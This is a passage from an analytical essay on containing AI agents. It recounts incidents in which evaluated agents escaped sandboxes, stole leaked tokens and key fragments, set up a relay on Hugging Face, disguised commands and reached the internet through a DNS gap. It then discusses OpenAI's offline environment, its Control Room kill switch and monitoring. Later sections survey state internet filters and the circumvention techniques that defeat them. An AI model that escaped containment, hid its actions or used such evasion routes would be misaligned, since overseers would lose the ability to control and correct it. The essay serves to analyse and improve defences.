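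OpenAI then stopped the evaluation, cut off the package store and at first denied all outbound traffic from the sandboxes. It also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The models ran on OpenAI's own machines throughout, so the company could stop the agents by stopping the runs. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family responsible, but on 29 July OpenAI shut down one more version that it had missed, which had been running with little traffic.

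Stopping a run also left in place whatever the agents had stored. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found pieces of an administrator's key that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain control of the store without having to break in themselves.

METR also found that in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another at least once, though always on a small scale. This could make such an event harder to investigate. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. If that holds generally, it supports keeping logs where the agent cannot write to them, as Airlock does.

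### When agents had permission to use the web

The July agents had to defeat a boundary before they could do anything outside it, but agents in a less noticed episode on 26 May did not. They were working on an unrelated research task and had access to web content through WebCache. They found six Hugging Face login tokens that users had accidentally exposed, and used them to write to the site. Fifty minutes after the first write, they were running their own relay on Hugging Face and had used it to send a search to Google. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode contributed to the July attack.

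The agents needed only one reachable site that hosts other people's programs, and somebody else's password. OpenAI's rules governed the agents' requests to WebCache, but not the requests the relay made from Hugging Face's computers. A proxy that allowed downloads and refused uploads would have stopped this relay, but it would also have blocked every legitimate task that involves filling in a form or publishing a file.

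Developers other than OpenAI have had such incidents. Green notes that Anthropic has found similar ones in its own systems and that Google's Gemini has attacked some websites. Outside investigators keep finding more traces of agent activity on public sites, so there have probably been more incidents than developers have disclosed.

### The access of 20 September

OpenAI spent the rest of the summer rebuilding its research systems. On 20 September a model in training reached the internet again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes this to a gap in DNS filtering. According to Green, the model used the gap to contact an outside chatbot.

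Each of these lookups is a small message that a resolver may pass on to servers outside the network. They are easy to overlook because people think of them as background infrastructure. A sandbox that blocks every web connection can still let messages out if its resolver resolves domain names for the whole internet. The access was limited, but even a low-bandwidth connection can carry a short question to a chatbot.

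Detection had improved a great deal between July and September. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the September breach within 15 minutes. The system that should then have shut the run down automatically failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half more hours. Almost all of the delay came after detection, whereas in July the delay had been in detection itself. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

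### An offline world and a faster off switch

OpenAI described the new arrangements in October and November. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* sets out an offline environment for training and evaluating frontier models, with several layers of isolation. The August technical report had already outlined how this could work. High-risk tasks would have no direct or indirect route to the internet and could use only a service that holds cached web content. An agent that requests a page would get a stored copy, and nothing outside would receive the request, so the agent could read web content but not send messages to anyone.

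Each high-risk task also runs in a virtual machine, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and an independent set around the whole group of computers. Neither the agents nor the services they use should be able to change these controls. This addresses the July failure, when an agent that could not get past the firewall only had to take over something that could. Part of the problem remains, because the service that holds the stored pages is itself a program that agents can reach. The August plan also allowed some lower-risk work to fetch live pages through the same service, case by case. A separate copy of the service with no outside connection would be safer for the highest-risk work.

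OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new environment. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November account, the models try to reach the real internet, break out of their sandboxes and contact other isolated agents. The October account reports escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be separate. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) also describes agents that exploited software flaws, entered restricted networks and developed ways of communicating. OpenAI resumed training with stronger defences but, according to 凤凰网, acknowledged that even several layers cannot be guaranteed to stop a more capable model.

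The attacking models were instructed to escape and had a great deal of computing power, so their success does not indicate how often a model would escape during ordinary training. Still, it shows that gaps remained in a system OpenAI had designed after a serious breach to counter this exact threat. It also let the company's engineers see those gaps first.

The other main change is a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the work models are doing across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the infrastructure that generates the output, so it doesn't depend on each research project having a working off switch. If Control Room itself fails, model output stops, so a failure should end the run, whereas in September the run continued after the shutdown system failed.

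When a model runs on the developer's own machines, Control Room has an advantage over network controls because it stops the agent whichever exit the agent has found. Like closing an exit, it does nothing about planted programs or stolen copies. In 35 seconds, a one-gigabit link could carry 4.4 gigabytes, or less than half a per cent of a one-terabyte weights file. Even over a link capped at 12.7 kilobits per second, RAND's example of a strict limit, the agent could send thirteen four-kilobyte messages in that time.

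The 35 seconds also start only once a person or program has decided to act. In August OpenAI aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expected them to pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30. That allows about an hour, in which an uncapped one-gigabit link could carry 450 gigabytes. An hour would still have been soon enough to interrupt the spread through Hugging Face, which took most of a day. By November, 凤凰网 reports, a confirmed breach of the boundary was supposed to pause the run automatically. That removes the slowest step, provided the monitor recognises the breach.

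### Were these just bad sandboxes?

This history can be read as a story about poor security. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who describes the essay as mostly refereeing other people's arguments, harshly criticizes OpenAI's response. According to Green, an internal team saw an agent on the message board in May and did nothing, and in July the company rebuilt the store without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. OpenAI itself says it ran these evaluations without the monitors that read models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out as they work) and without the instructions and safeguards it uses in its products. In a later test, the product version of the setup reduced how often models attacked infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

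OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this is an easier test than a new incident would be. Still, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and even a mediocre monitor might have caught some of it.

But the worst lapses did not let the agents out. The unpatched kernel helped agents spread through OpenAI's research systems on 19 July, and OpenAI reports that this played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Nobody knew about the flaw that let them out on 8 July, so faster patching would not have closed it. Better security practice could have ended the episode in May or June, but it could not have ensured that the rebuilt store would be secure.

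The opposite reading starts there and concludes that capable agents will get out of any sandbox people would realistically build. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in July that few people seemed ready to face the implications of what it called the first publicly known attack that an autonomous system had designed and carried out. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* objects to the word "magic" in these debates, because sceptics used to insist that AI would need magic to do things that companies then achieved by normal methods. The agents likewise succeeded with leaked passwords, software flaws and a shared server, which are the materials of ordinary computer crime. The red-teaming results strengthen the case, as does what happened in September, after OpenAI had spent two months rebuilding.

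I̶t still goes further than the evidence.

The September breach came from a configuration mistake, which supports the first reading. In the documented breakouts of 2026, the agents got out through services the designers had kept reachable, first the package store and then the resolver. When an agent tried to go straight through the outbound controls on 9 July, it failed. I expect a network engineer would draw the narrower lesson that every service an agent can reach is a possible exit, even if nobody thinks of it as one.

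Removing services is therefore more useful than inspecting them, but it does not prevent every escape. An agent can escape a virtual machine by attacking the isolation itself, without using any permitted service. The agent of 9 July had taken control of the virtual machine that its sandbox ran in. It is not known to have escaped that machine, and the outbound controls still refused its direct connection. This is a good reason to keep such controls even where few services remain.

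The two explanations predict different results. If the boundary was just built carelessly, OpenAI's red-teaming should find fewer gaps as engineers fix the ones already found. If capable agents can always find a way out, each stronger model should find new gaps in a boundary that the previous model couldn't get through. For now, poor security explains why the July breach lasted so long, and the agents' ability to find unknown flaws explains why they had a second way out.

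### What isolation costs a developer

OpenAI writes that the work after July took substantial engineering effort, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The September breach caused another eleven days of delay. Monitoring continually uses computing power because one model has to read what another writes, and OpenAI is devoting significantly more computing power to it. The red-teaming uses computing power too.

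Isolation also makes the work less realistic. An agent that learns from stored pages cannot log in to a live service, submit a form or deal with a site that has changed since it was saved, all of which customers want agents to do. Tests of hacking ability have a related problem. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The product safeguards would have made the test much safer, but the result would have reflected the safeguards as well as the model.

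Cutting an agent's internet connection can also make it harder to contain. The trouble began on 8 May, when an agent without internet access was given a task that needed it. OpenAI found that models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Some of that probing helped models complete tasks and earn rewards, and it became more common during training. A developer that blocks the network without checking which tasks depend on it may be teaching its models to look for gaps in the block. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and a good offline copy of the web should reduce the number of broken tasks.

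The offline environment covers models in training and evaluation, but customers buy agents to work on live systems, which requires live connections. Once a model is on sale, many of the networks its agents use to reach the internet belong to customers, hosting companies and internet providers, who know much less than the developer about what the agents are supposed to be doing.

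## How do national internet filters work, and whom do they stop?

States filter the internet by blocking selected sites, services or kinds of traffic, mostly with blocklists. China, Russia and Turkmenistan have built large filters, and researchers have measured them in enough detail to show what they stop, what they miss and what they block by accident.

### One connection through a filter

When someone in Beijing tries to open a forbidden foreign site, their computer first asks a resolver for the site's numerical address. China's national filter, commonly called the Great Firewall, inspects such requests as they cross the border and replies to forbidden ones with a forged answer. *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (Hoang, Niaki and colleagues, 2021) explains that the filter works on a copy of the traffic, so it cannot remove the true answer. But the forged answer usually arrives first because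 the filter is closer, and the computer accepts the first answer it receives. Many of the forged answers contain real addresses that belong to Facebook, Twitter or Dropbox, so the user may see an error page from an unrelated company. Turkmenistan's filter instead gives the address 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself.

If the computer already has the right address, the filter can discard all packets sent there. *TSPU* (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022) found that Russia's devices do this whatever the packets contain. The blocked addresses it found included some belonging to Google and to providers of VPNs (virtual private networks, which carry a user's traffic through a machine elsewhere). None of these addresses was in the state's register of banned sites.

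When many sites share one address, blocking that address blocks them all. A filter can be more precise by reading the name of the site, which the browser has to give the server so that it knows which one is wanted. The browser usually sends the name in its opening message, before encryption begins, in a field called the Server Name Indication. The filter can read this field even though it cannot read anything that follows. To block a site, China's filter sends both ends a forged "reset", a packet that tells a computer to drop the connection. Russia's devices sit directly in the path of the traffic, so they can remove the contents of the server's real reply and turn it into a reset.

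A newer protocol, QUIC, which carried over 30 per cent of web requests in 2024, encrypts even the opening message, but anyone watching the connection can work out the key to that message. Russia blocked the most common version of QUIC altogether in March 2022, whereas China blocks it selectively. In *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, Zohaib, Zao and colleagues ran tests between seven machines in China and six abroad. They found that since April 2024 the filter has decrypted the first packet, checked the name in it against a separate blocklist and, if it is listed, discarded whatever the user's computer sends to the same service for the next three minutes.

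Decrypting so many packets takes a lot of computing power, so the filter skips packets that probably come from servers. In traffic recorded at a US university, that shortcut would have excluded about 70 per cent of the relevant packets while still catching 92 per cent of opening messages. Even so, the filter blocks a smaller share of connections when traffic is heavy. In the tests, the packet containing the forbidden name reached the server before the block began. The block took effect within a second in over 90 per cent of cases but sometimes took as long as 7.5 seconds. A second research group, UPB SysSec, also found in *China Extended its SNI Censorship to QUIC* that the filter covered a limited list of names and worked inconsistently.

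A state can also throttle a connection, leaving it open but making it very slow. Russia slowed Twitter to about 130 kilobits per second in March 2021. In late February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, it slowed Twitter and part of Facebook to between 600 and 700 bytes per second, and about a week later it blocked them. At 650 bytes per second, a two-megabyte web page takes 51 minutes to load and a one-terabyte file of model weights would take 49 years, but a four-kilobyte message takes about six seconds. Throttling, like the bandwidth caps in data centres, therefore does little to hinder a short command.

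### At the border or inside the providers

China's national filter sits mainly where the country's networks connect to the rest of the world. It does not inspect traffic between two machines inside China, so it would not stop copies of a rogue agent running there from communicating with each other.

Russia could not easily copy this design, because thousands of private internet providers carry its traffic, with few natural points of control. For years each provider did its own blocking. A 2019 law required them to install devices, known by the Russian initials TSPU, that the regulator Roskomnadzor supplies and controls. Xue and colleagues studied these devices from home connections in St Petersburg, Moscow and Krasnoyarsk. They then searched for the devices from abroad, using the unusual way they handle packets that arrive in pieces. Of 4,005,138 address and port combinations tested across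 Russia, 1,013,600 were behind at least one device. In more than two-thirds of those cases, the device was within two network steps of the destination. The true coverage was probably higher, since the method could not detect devices that handle only outgoing traffic.

Central control made the blocking much more uniform. Xue and colleagues tested 10,000 names recently added to the register of banned sites. The state's devices blocked the same 9,655 on all three connections, while two providers' older filters blocked only 1,302 and 3,943. The devices were also reliable. In runs of 20,000 requests, they let through at most 0.27 per cent of what they should have blocked on two of the connections. On the third they let through up to 2.19 per cent, apparently because its traffic passed through only one device, while traffic on the others passed through at least two.

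But the researchers found little or no filtering on servers they rented in Russian data centres. That makes sense if the aim is to control what people read at home. It would be a serious gap in a system meant to contain an AI agent, which is more likely to run on a rented server than on a home computer.

Turkmenistan is a much easier country to filter. It has about six million people, 38 per cent of whom used the internet at the time of the main study, and only six networks with about 22,700 addresses between them. Nourin, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship*, traced all traffic from abroad through two gateways, with filtering equipment behind each. Even so, they could confirm active filtering at only about a third of the country's addresses, and sometimes the filter covered one address but not the next. The state's near-total control of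 the internet also depends on measures other than filtering. A state monopoly keeps access slow and extremely expensive, and people who use a VPN may face seven years in prison.

China has also added regional filtering. In August 2023, people in Henan, a province of nearly 100 million, began reporting that they could not open sites that worked elsewhere in the country. In *A Wall Behind A Wall*, Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025) found a separate filter there that checks traffic leaving the province, even when it is going to another part of China. They tested from seven cities and found a regional filter only in Henan. A network engineer told RFA (2025), a US-funded broadcaster, that Hebei, Tibet and Xinjiang had run similar systems for at least four years. This is one person's account, and the study neither supports nor contradicts it because the researchers had no machines in those three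 places.

A regional filter could in principle cut off copies of an agent in one province from those in another, but Henan's would do this badly because it acts only on packets whose headers have one particular form. Only 19 per cent of the encrypted web packets that Wu and colleagues recorded at a US university had that form. They estimate that the filter can block only about a fifth of the connections it targets, though traffic in Henan may differ from that on an American campus.

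### What the filters block by mistake

Many filters react to traffic from either direction, so researchers can measure them from abroad. Hoang and colleagues sent name requests from the United States to two machines in China that did not offer a name service, so any answer had to come from the filter. They then repeated the blocked requests from inside China. Nourin and colleagues also tested Turkmenistan's filter from abroad, but they had to keep changing machines because the filter stopped responding to the first one after a day. To work out the rule behind each block, both groups added random characters to a blocked name and checked whether the filter still reacted.

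| Filter and period | Names tested | Names blocked | Unrelated names that the rules also block |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, forged name answers, April–December 2020 (Hoang and colleagues) | 534 million | 311,000 | 41,000 |
| Turkmenistan, September 2022 (Nourin and colleagues) | 15.5 million | 122,000 | 5.4 million, from a wider list of 718 million |
| China, national filter on encrypted connections, December 2023–March 2025 (Wu and colleagues) | 227 million | 741,542 | no count |
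| Henan, the same test (Wu and colleagues) | 227 million | 4,196,532 | no count |

Most of the accidental blocks come from rules that match part of a domain name. China's rule against torproject.org, the site of a well-known anonymity tool, also blocks mentorproject.org. Three short names account for 15,000 of the 41,000 accidental blocks. One of Turkmenistan's rules blocks every name that contains "w.org". Another blocks names beginning with "doh.", apparently to stop people using DNS over HTTPS, a kind of encrypted name lookup. DOH is also the usual abbreviation for a department of health, so the rule blocks the websites of health authorities in the Philippines, the United Arab Emirates and several American states.

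Henan's filter sometimes blocked whole categories of addresses. On certain days in early 2024 it blocked all 5,334 of the .com.au names in the researchers' daily test, and for several weeks it blocked all 1,547 of the .org.uk names. It also blocked many American state government sites that the national filter did not block. Wu and colleagues think some of these blocks may be overblocking, but counting them would require knowing what the censor intended to block.

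The QUIC blocklist is wasteful in a different way. According to Lantern's summary of the study, the list contained 58,207 names, a third of which did not support QUIC. Lantern makes software for getting past filters. For Russia, Xue and colleagues mainly studied where the devices were and how they worked, but they warn that a device that handles only one direction of traffic may misidentify which side started a connection, and so block some connections it should allow.

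Some of the damage falls outside the censoring country. Hoang and colleagues found forged answers for 77,000 Chinese-censored names stored in popular public resolvers abroad, including Google's and Cloudflare's. When a lookup from London has to reach a name server in China, the filter forges the reply as it would for someone in Beijing. Operators can also make much larger mistakes, or what look like mistakes. GFW Report's *中国防火长城 (GFW) 已具备QUIC SNI审查能力* describes massive disruption on 20 August 2025, when China's filter blocked all traffic on port 443, which encrypted websites normally use.

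These counts may overstate the harm, because they are counts of names and most names get very few visitors. Only 1.3 per cent of the names at the root of China's blocking rules were among the 100,000 most popular sites, and blocking a site that nobody in the country visits does little harm there. Turkmenistan's 5.4 million accidental blocks are also less than 1 per cent of the names that Nourin and colleagues checked. But the censors overblocked even though they were looking for fixed names and had plenty of time to examine them. Operators who had to write rules within hours, against an agent that kept changing its addresses, would probably write broader ones.

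They would also have to act much faster than China's censors sometimes do. The national filter blocked most forbidden sites soon after they appeared in Hoang and colleagues' lists, but two coronavirus sites that appeared in April 2020 stayed accessible, one until July and the other until September.

### Why leaky filters still work on people

All of these filters leak, and people can often get past them with software called circumvention tools. The political scientist Margaret Roberts, in *Censored* (2018), explains why a government might be content with such a filter. She describes three ways censorship works, which are fear of punishment, flooding people with distracting material, and friction, which makes information harder to get. People can still read a blocked newspaper by finding a VPN, paying for it and putting up with its failures, but few want any particular article that much when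 something similar loads immediately.

Friction also provokes less resentment than an open ban, because users who get an error message often cannot tell a block from an ordinary fault. Users also have little reason to look for material they don't know is missing.

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang tested what happens when people can bypass censorship for free. They recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a random group free use of a circumvention tool for 18 months. Nearly half of that group never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time reading blocked foreign news. Free access on its own made very little difference to what the students learned about politics.

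Some of the students also received temporary encouragement to read foreign news, including quizzes with rewards for correct answers. They began to read it and continued after the encouragement stopped. Their knowledge and political attitudes changed substantially, but only a little of the information spread to their roommates. So the students had been uninterested partly because they did not know what foreign news could offer them. The first group's lack of interest is more striking because university students in Beijing are probably more curious about foreign news than most people in China, and better able to find it.

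The experiment changed access gradually and quietly. Hobbs and Roberts studied a sudden change in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong, and millions of people lost an app they used every day. They tracked Instagram posts tagged with locations in mainland China and found that roughly half of the previously active users kept posting, presumably by evading the block. VPN apps rose sharply in the download rankings. People who had found a way past the filter also used it to join Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years, and to read censored Wikipedia pages.

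This was an observational study, and the protests gave people another reason to look for foreign news that week. But its results fit well with the friction account. A small inconvenience deters people who don't much want the blocked material, but it fails when many people suddenly want it.

Even the Instagram block at least partly worked for the censor, since about half of the users gave up. A censor wants fewer people to read or say something, so it can reasonably judge a block by its average effect, and a few hundred thousand determined users with VPNs may not matter much. Containing a rogue agent depends on whether the most determined user gets through, because the agent may be that user.

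The failure rates in Russia make the difference concrete. On one of the three home connections, the most common kind of site blocking failed 0.084 per cent of the time. If each attempt gets through independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A person who tries five times has about a 0.4 per cent chance of getting through the filter at least once, while a program that tries a thousand times has a 57 per cent chance. The second figure is only a rough guide, because the filter's failures are unlikely to be fully independent and one successful connection may not be enough to do anything useful. Even so, a filter that blocks nearly every attempt can fail to contain a program that keeps trying.

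### Russia's mobile allowlist

Russia has begun to use a different kind of filter that is much harder for determined users to get around. dekoder's *Whitelist (Internetzensur)* (2026) describes a shift since about 2024 from blocking listed sites to restricting connections by default, so that only approved services work. In 2025 the authorities began cutting off mobile internet in many regions, usually citing the threat of Ukrainian drones, and then introduced a list of services that would stay available during the cuts.

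The list contained more than 900 services by 12 November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026). They include services from the technology company Yandex, the online shop Ozon, the classifieds site Avito, the state's public services portal and a national payment system. The digital development ministry chooses from popular Russian sites and proposals by government bodies, and security agencies must approve its choices.

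Someone who finds a relay abroad that the censor has missed can get past a blocklist but not an allowlist. The friction a blocklist creates discourages people who are not very interested in what it blocks, while a well-enforced allowlist also stops many who are.

Running an allowlist for a country is much harder than running one for a data centre. The minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in November that the list was close to its technical limit because mobile operators' equipment cannot handle an unlimited number of entries. In October the ministry was still drafting uniform rules for adding sites, according to CNews' *Власти разрабатывают единые понятные правила, по которым сайты попадут в «белый список»* (2026).

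The list has also let banned material through. At the end of August the ministry told hosting companies, and firms that deliver or protect other people's websites, to move approved sites into separate ranges of addresses. The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026) describes this as a way to fight VPNs and sites with banned content. Approved and unapproved sites probably shared addresses, so a filter that let in one also let in the other. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that the ministry was also acting against approved sites that carried banned material, including advertisements for VPNs.

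OpenAI's package store had a similar weakness on a much smaller scale, since it was a permitted service that also led somewhere else. Separate address ranges should make it harder to hide a forbidden site behind an approved one, but they do not affect what people can do on an approved site. Avito, for example, lets the public post text for strangers to read, and a short instruction to an AI agent would fit easily into an advertisement there.

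## Why do circumvention tools keep working?

A state could defeat every circumvention tool by cutting its networks off from the rest of the world. Few states do this for long, because their own companies and ministries need the same connections. Developers of circumvention tools exploit that need by making forbidden traffic resemble traffic the censor is unwilling to lose, or by sending it through servers the censor is unwilling to block. *Snowflake, a censorship circumvention system using temporary WebRTC proxies* (Bocovich, Breault and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting dilemma, in which the censor must either let some forbidden traffic through or block harmless traffic as well.

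A censor can know exactly how a tool works and still not block it, because any rule that would stop it would cause too much collateral damage.

### Four families of tools

Some tools depend on relays whose addresses the censor doesn't know. Tor, a network of relays that hides who is visiting which site, began with a public list of them, and China blocked the listed relays in 2009. *SoK*, a survey of how real censors behave (Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues, 2016), reports that Tor's developers had prepared unlisted relays called bridges, which they gave out by website and email. China's censors collected those addresses one by one. Bridges that people passed on by word of mouth lasted longer, but a relay known only to friends can't serve many people.

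Other tools disguise the traffic itself. They can make it look like something ordinary, such as a visit to an encrypted website or a video call, or make every byte look random so that the traffic has no recognisable features. The censor has a reason not to block a good imitation, though small errors can expose it. Random-looking traffic is easier to produce, but it gets through only while the censor allows traffic it cannot identify.

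A third group of tools uses short-lived volunteer proxies. People outside the filtered country let their browsers relay traffic for strangers, often only until they close the window. The proxy may be gone by the time a censor adds its address to a blocklist.

The last family sends traffic through large shared hosts, such as content delivery networks, which serve many unrelated websites from the same machines. The censor can tell that someone is connecting to the host, but not which of its customers the connection is for, so it can't block the tool without also blocking popular services. This method is expensive for the tool's developers, who pay for the bandwidth, and the host can withdraw the service.

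### Russia's two attempts to block Telegram

In April 2018 a Moscow court ordered the blocking of the messaging app Telegram because it refused to give Russia's security service, the FSB, the means to decrypt messages. Whenever the regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked Telegram's addresses, Telegram moved to new ones at large cloud companies. Roskomnadzor responded by blocking whole ranges of addresses, many of them belonging to Amazon and Google. Nearly all of the millions of addresses it blocked had nothing to do with Telegram, and unrelated services stopped working. Telegram remained available to most of its users, and Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in June 2020.

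Telegram could rent a new address for very little, while each new range that Roskomnadzor blocked disrupted more of the services Russians used every day. To stop Telegram by blocking addresses, Russia would have had to block two of the world's largest cloud companies, and it was not willing to.

Russia then worked to make precise blocking easier. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet censorship* (2026) traces the 2019 law on centrally controlled filtering devices to lessons from this failure. The Russian budget for the next three years includes a record 60 billion roubles for filtering traffic.

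A second attempt to block Telegram began in February 2026, according to a news report cited by ACF, the anti-corruption foundation that Alexei Navalny started. By June, Russians were complaining that the app's notifications arrived only with a VPN switched on, Lenta.ru reported in *Россияне пожаловались на блокировку одной функции в Telegram* (2026). Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026) reports that the FSB charged Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in his absence with assisting terrorist activity, and that 16 countries have restricted the app at some point.

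The clearest sign of technical progress came in November. *Прокси для Telegram живут считаные минуты. РКН вышел на новый уровень блокировок* (Antipov, 2026) reports that proxies for Telegram now last only minutes, because the filters can cut individual connections without blocking the underlying infrastructure. If so, Russia can now stop a proxy on a cloud company's servers without blocking the company's other services, which it could not do in 2018. However, the filtering devices cannot always handle the volume of traffic, so blocked services sometimes become reachable, according to a telecoms market source in Mediazona's *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026).

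Russia's two attempts to block Telegram suggest that the collateral damage from blocking a tool can change. In 2018, blocking Telegram meant also blocking a large part of the commercial internet. By 2026 Russia had spent heavily on equipment to reduce that damage, and Telegram's users were worse off as a result, though many could still get through with a VPN.

### China's rule against random-looking traffic

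On 6 November 2021, people in China began reporting that several popular circumvention tools had stopped working. All of them used full encryption, so even their first packets looked random and had no fixed pattern for a filter to match. Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023), in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, worked out how China had blocked them. They sent specially made packets between machines in China and the United States and recorded which ones led to a block.

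The filter did not try to recognise the tools. It recognised ordinary traffic, exempted it and treated whatever remained as suspect. To do this it examined only the first packet of data that a user's computer sent, and let the connection continue if any of these was true:

- the packet began like ordinary or encrypted web traffic;
- it contained enough readable text, either at the start, in one long run or in more than half of its bytes;
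- its ones and zeros were noticeably out of balance.

The last test works because a byte has eight bits, and in random data about four of them are ones. The filter exempted packets that averaged at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 ones per byte. If a packet met none of the conditions, the filter could block the connection and then refuse further connections from that computer to the same service for three minutes.

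Some harmless programs also send data that looks random. To estimate how many the rule would affect, Wu and colleagues tested it, without blocking anything, on 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder between July and September 2022. It would have blocked about 0.6 per cent of them. The researchers expected little or no circumvention on an American campus, so nearly all of those blocks would have been mistakes.

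Because circumvention is rare, even a 0.6 per cent error rate can make most blocks wrong. Suppose one connection in a thousand belongs to a circumvention tool and the rule catches every one. Out of a million connections, it would correctly block 1,000 and wrongly block about 6,000, so about six in every seven blocks would be mistakes.

China limited the damage in two ways. First, it applied the rule only to certain ranges of foreign addresses, mostly at companies that rent out servers, where people often run proxies. In a scan of 5.5 million addresses, 98 per cent were unaffected. Second, within those ranges, the filter blocked only about 26 per cent of the connections that matched the rule, apparently at random. This reduced the share of ordinary connections wrongly blocked there from 0.6 to about 0.16 per cent, not counting the three-minute blocks that follow. If ordinary traffic were spread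 evenly across all addresses, which it isn't, the rule would wrongly block about three connections in 100,000.

Acting on only a quarter of matching connections may seem to give most of the benefit away, but it cost the censor much less than that. A person browsing through a proxy may open many connections in a few minutes. If each has a 26.3 per cent chance of triggering the block, the chance of getting through ten in a row is

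(1 − 0.263)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

So about 95 per cent of such users would lose their proxy, at least for three minutes, while a harmless program that made one random-looking connection would usually not be blocked.

The narrow rule was also easy to get around once researchers understood it. Wu and colleagues gave their findings to the developers of the affected tools, who changed the start of their traffic to qualify for an exemption. Psiphon, Outline and other tools, with millions of users between them, began adopting these changes in January 2022, and the changes reportedly still worked in February 2023. China could have removed exemptions, but each one protected a large amount of ordinary traffic. In the Colorado test, the exemption for traffic resembling encrypted web traffic covered 89 per cent of connections by itself.

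The blocking stopped on 15 March 2023. In a later presentation, Wu and colleagues noted that it had begun two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's central committee and ended two days after Xi Jinping's re-election as president. The timing suggests that China accepted more collateral damage during a politically sensitive period. But most of the big circumvention tools had been evading the rule for over a year by then, so China may have stopped because the blocking was no longer worth the effort.

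### Snowflake and its 140,000 proxies

Snowflake, a tool for reaching Tor from a filtered country, combines three of the families. Its proxies are mostly volunteers' browsers, and users find them through large shared hosts. Its traffic uses WebRTC, the technology behind browser video calls. When a volunteer closes the browser, Snowflake finds another proxy and continues the same session.

The system had about 40 users at a time in early 2020, when a session still ended whenever its proxy disappeared. By March 2024 it averaged 35,000 users and carried about 29 terabytes a day. Bocovich and colleagues put those users at 1.2 per cent of all Tor users, which implies about three million in total.

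About 140,000 proxy addresses were active each day, compared with about 1,900 traditional Tor bridges. Only 38 per cent of the proxies seen in one 24-hour period were still there a day later, so a censor that managed to list every proxy today would be missing most of tomorrow's. China was able to block the proxies by address in May 2019, when there were only a few fixed ones, but this problem went away as their number grew.

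Attempts to block Snowflake have often increased its use, because people move to it when weaker tools fail. In December 2021, some Russian providers blocked most ways of reaching Tor, including Snowflake. Within a few weeks, Snowflake's developers fixed the flaw that had made it detectable, and its Russian users rose from about 400 to over 4,000 by the end of December. During the protests in Iran in September 2022, Iranians' share of Snowflake's users rose from 1 per cent to 67 per cent in four days.

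Snowflake Daily Operations (2025), a project that collects donations for one of the system's main servers, has more recent figures. By October 2025, Russians were the largest group of users. In January 2026, the total number of users tripled in six days as an internet shutdown in Iran eased. The country figures are rough because many users who appear to be in the United States, and some who appear to be in Britain, are probably in Iran.

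There are no comparable counts for VPNs, which many separate companies run. They are widely used in Russia, according to Eckel's *Russia Wants To Build a State-Run VPN. What Could Go Wrong?* (2026), and the state has been blocking them one service and one protocol at a time. Roskomnadzor had blocked 469 VPN services by February 2026, and the authorities had also been blocking the three most popular VPN protocols since December 2025, Human Rights Watch reported in *Russia digital iron curtain falls on internet freedom protection day* (2026). In August, users of Amnezia, Paper VPN and other services reported new disruption, according to Radio Svoboda's *Роскомнадзор затруднил работу популярных VPN-сервисов*. In China, many people buy access from commercial resellers nicknamed "airports", the subject of *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026).

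VPNs are hard to ban outright because companies use the same technology to connect their offices. Russia's 2017 law on VPNs exempted the authorities and companies that needed unrestricted access for technical reasons. Meduza reports that the government now wants to put corporate networks under FSB oversight and make mobile internet much more expensive for VPN users. If FSB oversight gave the state a list of approved business connections, it could block other VPN connections with less harm to companies, and business use of VPNs would protect ordinary users less.

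### Do censors still prefer cheap attacks?

Researchers who study circumvention often worry about a censor who records traffic for a long time and finds statistical differences in packet size and timing. Tschantz and colleagues checked whether real censors did this. They reviewed 31 measurement studies and searched 747 blog posts and 13,337 bug reports from Tor for accounts of actual blocking, then compared what they found with the attacks researchers had tested.

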